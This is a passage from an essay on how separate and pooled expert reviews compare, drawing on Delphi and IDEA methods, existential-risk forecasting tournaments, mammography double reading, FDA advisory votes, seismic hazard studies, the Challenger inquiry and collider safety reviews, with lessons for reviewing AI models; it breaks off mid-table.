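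This is the best evidence for pooling estimates, because it covers real events over many months. But part of the gain came from weighting forecasters by their past accuracy, and nobody has a record of forecasting unprecedented catastrophes. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowd prediction systems* that small crowds of elite forecasters outperformed larger crowds, but using such crowds also requires a way to identify elite forecasters.

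Teams can also be wrong together. In September 2011, forecasters had to predict whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This one question does not show that teams are generally worse at rare events. But a reviewer of dangerous technology is mostly concerned with rare events, and can learn little about them from an average over 199 questions.

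### Private estimates before discussion

Several procedures try to keep the benefits of both arrangements by having people write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the oldest of them, the **Delphi method**, in 1963. It works as follows:

1. Each member answers privately and gives reasons.
2. A moderator sends everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
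3. Each member reconsiders and answers again, also privately.
4. The moderator repeats the exchange until opinions settle, then reports the mean or median.

Delphi's anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to rank. It also lets members change their minds without anyone knowing. In the councils that Mill admired, by contrast, everyone knew what each adviser had said.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed tests of Delphi in 1999. Gürçay and colleagues note that in most of these tests, the final answers were more accurate than the average of independent estimates. Fewer tests compared Delphi with ordinary discussion groups, but Delphi did better in most of those too. Rowe and Wright did not find consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Accuracy also appears to depend on what the moderator sends back. In a 1974 experiment by Roger Best, members who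 received one another's reasons as well as a statistical summary became more accurate than members who received only the summary.

The **IDEA protocol**, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, keeps the private rounds but lets members talk between them. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Members first research the question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows everyone's estimates to the group and leads a discussion, in which members compare evidence and clear up differences in how they understood the question. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages them. Nobody has to agree with anyone else. (Expert studies of earthquake hazard also combine individual estimates with structured discussion.)

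For the three teams that put the chance of serious misuse at 1%, 5% and 30%, discussion under this protocol might reveal that the first team counted only successful attacks by novices, while the third included attacks by governments. An average of their first estimates would have been meaningless because they were answering different questions. After the teams agree on a definition, their estimates might be 4%, 5% and 9%. The developer would see both rounds and could ask the third team why its estimate still differs.

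In a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested whether the second round improves on the first. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to estimate future conditions on the reef, and scored the answers once the real values were known. The average of a group's estimates was nearly always better than those of its individual members, and both improved further after discussion. No group answered twice without talking, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Students in the study by Gürçay and colleagues gained nothing from a second attempt alone, though they were answering trivia questions and took only a few minutes.

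IDEA groups also competed in the IARPA tournament. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes how members justified their forecasts, shared material and rated the quality of one another's comments. The first estimates remain on record, so a reader can see who changed their estimate and by how much.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who begin with firm opinions may not change them at all. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the chance that humanity would suffer a catastrophe or go extinct by 2100. They published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

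The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of either superforecasters or experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

The experts and superforecasters exchanged millions of words but hardly converged. Their largest disagreement was about AI. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger and colleagues were puzzled that people with an incentive to persuade one another had moved so little.

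The students in Zurich had converged after seeing only numbers, but they had no settled opinion about the murder rate. In the tests of tricky questions, most of the learning came from people who admitted they were undecided. Few participants in the tournament are likely to have been undecided about AI after years of thinking about it or forecasting for a living. A question about 2100 also could not resolve in time to show any of them that they were wrong.

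A joint report from the two camps would have had to hide this disagreement or describe it. Averaging their medians would have given a risk of about 1.7%, which was neither camp's view. If the organisers had invited only one kind of participant, the panel would have seemed to agree much more than informed people really did.

In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive exchange, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend about two months looking for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at about 20%, and the sceptics' at about 0.12%, both close to where they had started. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave medians of 40% and 30%, which suggests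 that much of their dispute was about how soon such outcomes might happen and how bad they would be.

By 2025 the institute could score the first tournament's short-term questions. Overall, superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how large they thought the long-term risks were, so decision-makers had no good reason, based on the scores, to adopt one camp's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

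## Records from mammography, drug approval and earthquake hazard studies

Researchers can use the records of radiologists, advisers on new drugs and seismologists to check whether the patterns found among students also appear among trained staff, whose mistakes can kill people. Institutions seldom choose between separate and pooled review at random, but researchers can partly correct for this when both methods are used on the same cases, or when an agency changes its rules on a known date.

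### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening programmes X-ray women without symptoms, fewer than one in a hundred of whom turn out to have cancer. In **double reading**, two radiologists examine every image. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (2022), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, call this the current standard in Britain and Europe. The reading is "blinded" if neither radiologist knows the other's verdict, which makes it a separate review.

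Programmes differ in what they do when the readers disagree. They can recall the woman for further tests if either reader is suspicious (the any-reviewer rule), or first try to settle the disagreement by having radiologists discuss the image (consensus) or asking another radiologist to decide (arbitration). Two radiologists read each mammogram independently in Germany, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

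*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* compares reading by one radiologist with reading by two on the same 99,013 examinations. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second radiologists recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per thousand women, and the number of false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per thousand. Both results come from the same images, so differences between hospitals can't explain the gain.

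About 13% of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. First readers found one cancer for every 161 images, while second readers added one for every 1,200 or so. The nine teams of software inspectors had similarly diminishing returns.

These figures also show that the overlap between two reviewers can be a misleading guide to how many cancers both missed. If the second radiologists had found 616 cancers in total, as many as the first, 534 cancers would be on both lists, and the capture-recapture formula would put the true total at about 711, with only 13 still undiscovered. Real programmes miss far more. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers, despite double reading. At that rate, the 698 cancers found here would leave about 300 undetected. Some of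 those would have grown after the examination or been invisible on the image, so no reader could have found them. Two trained readers would have overlooked the others, probably because they were hard to see.

Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of consensus meetings at one screening unit. The readers had disagreed about 815 women. After the meetings, the unit recalled 312 of them, of whom 40 had cancer, and returned the other 503 to routine screening. Recalling every woman whom either reader suspected would have meant 503 more recalls, but the figures don't include how many of those women had a cancer that one reader had correctly spotted. Meetings also filtered out false alarms in the software experiments.

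Consensus meetings also take little time, because radiologists discuss only the disputed images. A developer with three separate reports on an AI model could likewise limit discussion to the findings that the teams dispute. But both radiologists have looked at every image, whereas a red team that doesn't report a flaw may not have looked for it, so its silence may not mean that it disagrees.

### Software in place of a reader

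Researchers have tried for years to replace one of the two radiologists with software that marks suspicious areas. In a 2008 study by Gilbert and colleagues, summarised in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, the mammograms of 28,204 women were read both by two readers and by one reader using the software. The single reader with software found nearly the same number of cancers but recalled more women, which meant more false alarms.

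More recent software learns from large collections of mammograms. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading assisted by such a system, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also advised the radiologists on the images they were reading.

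*Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, shown below with results from the earlier comparisons. Figures are comparable only within each pair, because the women and programmes differed between pairs.

| Comparison | Arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,013 examinations | One reader | 6.2 | 30 |
| | Recall by either of two readers | 7.0 | 36 |
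| Gilbert and colleagues | One reader with older software | 7.02 | 39 |
| | Two readers | 7.06 | 34 |
| MASAI, interim results | One or two readers with AI | 6.1 | 22 |
| | Standard double reading | 5.1 | 20 |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the later analysis, in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. A higher detection rate isn't always a benefit, since screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, which was 12% lower with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show only that AI-supported reading was no worse.

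MASAI is the strongest evidence here because it assigned women at random, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The trial removed the second reader for most women and also showed the remaining radiologists the AI system's assessment, so their readings were not independent of it. A second reader who looks only at high-risk images is also more likely to find something than one who looks at everything. A developer could assign its reviewers in the same way, with one team for most of a system and several for the parts where a flaw would be most likely or most harmful.

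In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues kept the software separate. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's score, and any examination above a set score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader* reports that they found triple reading superior to conventional reading. The theory of complementary methods predicts this, since a system that works differently from a radiologist may catch what two radiologists both miss. *Performance across different versions* reports that about 45% of interval cancers had received the highest risk score at the previous screening. But the system also gives that score to many healthy women, so a radiologist would still have had to recognise the cancer.

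### How drug advisers vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes advisory committees for some of its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. The members are mostly outside doctors and scientists, along with representatives of patients and consumers. They read briefing documents, question the manufacturer and FDA staff, and discuss the evidence, usually for a whole day. They then vote on set questions, such as whether the product is effective. The FDA doesn't have to take their advice. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, finds that the agency followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones.

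Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn and gave their reasons as they voted. The FDA feared that later voters were following earlier ones, as in an information cascade, so since then members have voted by pressing buttons at the same time and explained their votes afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe the new votes as still open, but simultaneous and visual instead of oral.

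About 45% of FDA advisory committee votes were unanimous before oral voting was abolished, compared with 26% afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, conclude that people had underestimated the effect of oral voting and of abolishing it. But the fall in unanimity does not show how many members had been copying others, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without hearing the other votes.

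In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) used a statistical model to estimate how many members were influenced by earlier votes. They assumed that some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also consider the votes they have heard. By comparing votes under the two procedures, they estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of the votes cast in turn went against the member's own assessment for this reason, because earlier votes often agree with what a member already thinks. On a committee of 12, that is about one copied vote per question, which could decide a close vote but would not often change a lopsided one.

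*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory* examines meetings of the panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority, as were, to a lesser extent, members who voted later. If members mainly copied their predecessors, late voters should have joined the majority. However, the analysis leaves out unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete, so the results are stronger evidence against copying in contested votes than against copying in general.

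The change may also have affected the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange* argues that members who vote simultaneously have more reason to question one another beforehand, because they won't hear their colleagues' verdicts before casting their own votes. To test this, the researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely each meeting's words were spread. After 2007, discussions covered a wider range of topics, members addressed more of their questions to one another, and their speaking times became more equal.

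Once the researchers allowed for this wider range, the voting method had no statistically significant effect on unanimity. They attributed about half of the fall in unanimity to broader discussion, so they doubt that copying was the main cause. But they did not randomly assign committees to have broad discussions. If the FDA brought harder cases to its committees after 2007, members would have had more to discuss and more to disagree on, whatever the voting method. The researchers adjusted for several signs of difficulty but could not measure difficulty directly.

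The advice also seems to have improved. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 under the old method later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 14 of 43 under the old method later received one, compared with 6 of 68 under the new one. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

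These comparisons are suggestive at best. The newer drugs had been on sale for less time, so problems had had less time to emerge. After the researchers corrected for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. All the committees changed their method at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. The records also don't show how many good drugs the committees rejected, because rejected drugs rarely reach patients.

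Even so, the change required almost no extra resources and left the discussion intact. This suggests that a pooled panel on an AI model should at least have its members record their verdicts before they hear anyone else's. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol also collect private estimates before the discussion.

Some officials have questioned whether the committees should vote at all. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes" and toward more discussion. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other officials defended the votes because they make clear what the committee concluded. A yes-or-no question can hide why members disagree, but a discussion without a vote allows an agency to pick out the remarks it prefers. A vote followed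 by each member's reasons, as in the councils Mill admired, avoids both problems.

### Two estimates for the same nuclear plants

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how often an earthquake might shake the site harder than the plant can withstand. Seismologists calculate a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that shaking at the site will exceed each level. To calculate it, they estimate where earthquakes can start, how large and frequent they are, and how much the shaking weakens with distance. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that experts can interpret the same data very differently.

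In 1989, two organisations published hazard curves for most of the nuclear plants in that region. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. It kept its experts largely separate, questioning them individually and then combining their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, pooled its earth scientists into several teams and took one set of judgements from each team. EPRI's own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

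The two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most sites, and Livermore's were generally higher. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that their medians differed much less. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92 in 100,000. The median is 2, but the mean is 20, almost entirely because of the fifth expert's estimate. An estimate that is far too low has no comparable effect, since replacing the 1 with zero would barely change the mean. Similarly, the three teams' estimates of serious misuse have a median of 5% but a mean of 12%.

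Livermore had such an expert, the fifth member of its ground-motion panel. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, Livermore recognised that his input could dominate the highest estimates, particularly at sites on rock. Two other specialists questioned how he had used western US data to predict shaking in the East, so Livermore's range may have been too wide. But the same document warns that EPRI may have understated its uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, which would make its range too narrow.

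The fifth expert explains much of the gap at rock sites, but probably not all of it. Budnitz and colleagues write that several follow-up studies found no completely satisfactory explanation. The gap also can't be used to measure how pooling experts affects an estimate, because the studies differed in their ground-motion models and in who paid for them as well. EPRI's funders owned nuclear plants and stood to gain from low estimates.

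One benefit of the disagreement was that it showed regulators how much the result depended on the procedure. If only one study had existed, they could easily have taken its mean as settled.

### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven specialists chaired by Budnitz, to recommend a better method. The method in its 1997 report took the committee's name. The committee concluded that studies differed mainly because of their procedures, and that many earlier ones had given experts too little time to argue face to face.

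The SSHAC procedure assigns experts distinct roles. A **proponent** defends a particular model. An **evaluator** weighs all the credible models, including those they dislike. An **integrator** combines the evaluations into one probability distribution and takes responsibility for it. The committee complained that earlier studies had spread responsibility over so many people that nobody was accountable for the result. Bentham had made a similar complaint about boards.

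The committee also defined four levels of study, which the NRC describes as increasing in complexity and cost:

1. The integrator works from the published literature and personal experience.
2. The integrator also contacts proponents and other specialists.
3. The integrator brings them together to debate the alternatives.
4. A panel of evaluators gives formal judgements, and a facilitator leads their discussions and combines the results.

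At the fourth level, each panel member first gives a personal evaluation, then estimates what the whole community of informed experts would conclude. The committee hoped members could agree on a fair description of their scientific disagreement. It didn't expect them to agree on the science itself, which is much harder. At one of its workshops, experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could have only one, but their answers were remarkably similar when they divided weight among all the models.

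This aim also determines how the procedure treats outliers. Budnitz and colleagues mention a past study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could occur throughout the Northwest. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give his view a fifth of the total weight. If he admits that only one in a hundred specialists would agree with him, the integrator can reduce that to one hundredth. In the example above, that would reduce the mean from 20 to about 3 in 100,000.

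However, an unpopular opinion may be correct. If there is a one in five chance that the fifth expert is right, a mean of 20 is a sensible figure for someone planning a nuclear plant, and 3 is far too low. The number of experts who share his view is only indirect evidence of whether it is true. The committee did require that an outlier's position also lack support in data or reasoning, and it wanted him to have every chance to defend it. But the integrator and the rest of the panel judge that support, and their own views are in dispute. The risk of dismissing a correct warning is greater for a new technology, where the community of experts may be small and may have learned from the same few papers.

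The procedure also deliberately gives up independence between reviewers. Budnitz and colleagues thought fully independent experts were virtually impossible to find, so they wanted everyone to study the same data and models. Sharing them helps remove misunderstandings but makes correlated errors more likely. A National Academies panel that reviewed the report thought its most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study.

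SSHAC is still in use, and the NRC treats its October 2018 guidelines as the most recent description of the process. The newer guidance calls for the range of technically defensible interpretations instead of an estimate of what the expert community believes. This partly answers the objection about popularity, although someone still has to decide which interpretations are defensible.

In 2012, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI released a joint model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. The model took four years and $7 million to develop, according to Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S.* It essentially replaced the models in use since the late 1980s. The SSHAC committee had said that its method would succeed if different groups could apply it independently and get comparable results, but with a single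 joint model, regulators have no second result to compare.

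## Separate opinions on the space shuttle and particle colliders

When a danger has only one official study, a second opinion can come from a panel member who writes separately or from scientists at another institution. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote separately after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. In 1999, physicists in Geneva and the American laboratory's own panel both checked whether a new particle collider there could destroy the Earth. In both cases, experts had to judge the chance of a rare disaster without the long record of outcomes that radiologists have.

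### Feynman and the Rogers Commission

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. President Reagan appointed a commission and gave it 120 days to find the cause and recommend how to prevent another accident. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired it. The members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride, the air force general Donald Kutyna, several engineers, and Feynman. They delivered a unanimous report in June.

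That report was already harsh, and it showed without any separate opinion that NASA had disregarded warnings. It found that a rubber O-ring seal had failed in a joint of one of the two booster rockets. It called the decision to launch flawed because the officials who made it did not know that engineers at Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against flying in such cold weather. It also described how NASA and Thiokol had accepted worsening damage to the seals from flight to flight, and quoted Feynman's comparison of this practice to Russian roulette.

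Feynman's appendix to the report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, mainly added estimates of the risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman sided with the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible with mature designs and careful inspection, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. The shuttle's record of two losses in 135 flights supports him. The chance of at least two losses would be 39% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000. NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, so the risk was not constant,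 but that cannot explain such a large difference.

To find out whether the disagreement was limited to the boosters, Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
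| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of the engineers at Marshall. The highest estimate of the risk of failure came from the person with the least stake in the engines. Four estimates are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if independence from the developer affects estimates of risk.

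In a lecture about the investigation, Feynman (1987) described how he obtained some of these figures. He had asked to see engineers at Marshall without their managers, but managers came too. He asked three engineers and one manager each to write down the chance that the engines would make a flight fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200 (the appendix gives 1 in 300). The manager wrote that he could not quantify it but, when questioned, said 1 in 100,000. Feynman had collected private answers before any discussion, as the Delphi method does. If the manager had spoken first, the engineers might have kept their estimates to themselves.

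Feynman found no such gap in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version the way a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. The group had found only about six such errors in the history of the program. Feynman considered this separate checking inside NASA excellent, but managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

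### How the appendix got into print

Feynman believed that he was the only commissioner with no ties that might stop him from speaking freely. Kutyna was still in the air force and Ride still worked for NASA. But others helped Feynman investigate. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory told him about scorched O-rings before the commission first met. NASA's acting head, a former student of his, arranged private briefings. Kutyna telephoned to ask what cold does to rubber, which led Feynman to dip a piece of O-ring in iced water at a televised hearing and show that it lost its springiness. Feynman credited Kutyna with the idea. Decades later, Kutyna said that Ride had given him the clue and that he had passed it on in a way that would protect her.

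The appendix was therefore one member's opinion within a pooled review. Feynman's place on the commission gave him the right to question the engineers at Marshall, and without it he might never have received Kutyna's hint. He could use what he learned publicly because he had no other employer to answer to.

The commission also nearly lost Feynman's findings. He sent his text to its executive officer, Alton Keel, who said he would show it to the other members. Weeks later, Feynman discovered that none of them had seen it. By his account, their meetings dealt with punctuation, typography and the colour of the cover, and they never really discussed ideas. Keel then marked large parts of the appendix for deletion because they repeated the main report.

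Meanwhile, Rogers proposed a final recommendation that the government and the nation continue to support NASA. Feynman objected, and Rogers told him that the other members had all approved it by telephone. When Feynman called three of them, two had never heard of it. He sent Rogers a telegram asking him to remove his signature from the report unless the recommendation was dropped and the appendix appeared without further changes. They compromised. The commission printed the appendix and turned the recommendation into a closing remark that "urges" support instead of strongly recommending it. (Motherboard reports that Feynman threatened to resign, but in his own account he threatened only to withdraw his signature.)

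A reader of the unanimous report would have known nothing of this dispute. Unanimity gave Feynman leverage because the commission would have been embarrassed to publish the report without his name. A less famous member might have had to give in. The appendix did give readers an opinion with its author's name and reasons, which is what Mill wanted from advisers.

Most of this story comes from Feynman himself, and people remember it because he was right and told it well. Nobody has collected the personal statements by members of other inquiries that turned out to be wrong, so the case shows that a joint report can omit something important that one member knows, but not how often this happens.

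### Two analyses of the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. That summer, *Scientific American* published a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another danger that he called "not plausible". The collisions might create a **strangelet**, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had turned the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

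Newspapers covered the story. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report before the month was over. One was Wilczek, and another, Wit Busza, led one of the experiments planned for RHIC. The director asked them to reduce the arguments to "a single comprehensive report", so this was a pooled review by people close to the project.

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied on two arguments about strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. The first argument was theoretical. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, strangelets to last long enough, the collisions to produce them, and their charge to be negative. Experts considered each condition unlikely. The second argument was empirical and relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking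 the Moon for billions of years. About 10^28 of these impacts were high-energy collisions between two iron nuclei, whereas RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. Because the Moon still exists, they reasoned, such collisions must be safe.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists associated with the European particle physics laboratory CERN, found a gap in the argument from the Moon. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* pointed out that a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the products fly onwards at close to the speed of light. A strangelet made in this way would probably break up in the lunar soil before it could stop and start growing, which might be the only reason the Moon has survived. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest.

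Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, some of them nearly head-on, as the beams do at RHIC. Any slow strangelets these collisions made would drift into the gas that forms stars and later blow those stars up. But only about five stars explode per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 1 in 500 million per year of running RHIC.

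The two groups were not fully separate. Busza and colleagues had read a draft of the CERN paper and discussed it with its authors, and their October report already responded to the criticism. They found the idea that strangelets would form only at rest hard to justify, but they used the argument about stars to cover it. If the CERN physicists had been members of the Brookhaven panel, the gap might still have been noticed. But because they published separately, outsiders could see that one of the panel's main arguments depended on an assumption that other experts did not accept.

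Their motives also differed. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, which was planning similar experiments. But a serious scare about RHIC would have threatened those experiments too, and Dar and colleagues admitted that the safety margin they calculated was about 50,000 times smaller for CERN's planned machine than for RHIC.

Both groups missed a gap in the argument about stars. A strangelet might last long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decay before it could reach a star. *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero, 2001) quotes the Brookhaven panel's revised paper of May 2000, in which the panel accepted that this would make the limit from stars useless. The panel thanked Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, and Wagner, who wrote the original letter, for correspondence on the subject. Wagner had also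 suggested that even positively charged strangelets might consume the Earth, but the panel rejected this with a standard calculation from nuclear physics.

In the revised paper, the panel relied on theory and no longer claimed that cosmic rays alone gave ample reassurance. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described further ways the limits could fail, but these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

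### Opposed teams and acceptable risks

The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC, but he disliked how physicists were discussing it. He thought that both groups had set out to reassure the public, and that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. He proposed assigning two teams of experts to such questions. A blue team would assess the danger as objectively as it could, while a red team would try to prove, with sound scientific arguments, that the experiment was dangerous. The teams would then compare and debate their findings. Calogero regarded both analyses of RHIC as the work of blue teams.

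This is separate review with different instructions, which addresses a weakness in the Brookhaven case. Two groups with the same training and the same hope of finding no danger are likely to make correlated errors. A red team has a reason to look for the strangelet that decays too soon, but it will also produce more false alarms because its task is to find something wrong. Physicists who privately think the experiment is safe may attack it half-heartedly, so the red team would ideally include people with real doubts, such as Kent.

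In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) criticised both groups' assumption about how small a risk must be to be acceptable. The CERN limit allowed a chance of disaster of up to 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With a world population of six billion, this is an expected loss of up to 120 lives. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

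Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits, not estimates, and he thought the true risk might well be zero. But both groups had presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. Dar and colleagues had written that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the yearly risk were at their limit, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be 63%. The Brookhaven panel had written of "a comfortable margin of error" for a limit that, by Kent's calculation, allowed about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Neither group was made up of risk specialists, and they made similar mistakes even though they worked separately.

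Kent compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to the few people most exposed below one in a million. Scaled to the whole human population, that standard would require a yearly risk well below 1 in 10^15. Calogero would have accepted 1 in 10^12. Kent wanted society to agree on a threshold before anyone builds a machine, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He also believed that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the panel's first report, and knew of no attempt to renew that approval after the revision.

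CERN later commissioned its own reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began operating in 2008. A group of six physicists reported in 2003, and a group of five, most of them from CERN, updated the work in 2008. By then, some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that even long-lived black holes would be harmless. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and if they were dangerous, some would have stopped inside very dense stars and destroyed them, yet such stars still exist. The argument relied on dense stars because black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth, much the same problem that Dar and colleagues had noticed with the Moon. CERN's scientific policy committee endorsed the 2008 report, but neither review used opposed teams as Calogero had proposed.

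RHIC and the LHC have both run for years without harm. This rules out a high yearly risk, but it is almost no help in distinguishing a risk of 1 in a million from zero, so it cannot show which reviewers reasoned best. A catastrophe could not have shown this either, because no one would have survived it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The collider reviews produced some extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that such a number is really the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The argument may rest on a mistaken theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full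 calculation is:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

For example, suppose someone in 1985 was 90% sure that NASA's managers were right to put the shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000, and thought that if the managers were wrong, the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right. The overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure, and nearly all of it would come from the possibility that the managers were wrong.

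For a collider, suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10^40, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a billion. These figures are only illustrative:

| Case for safety | Chance that the whole case is flawed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
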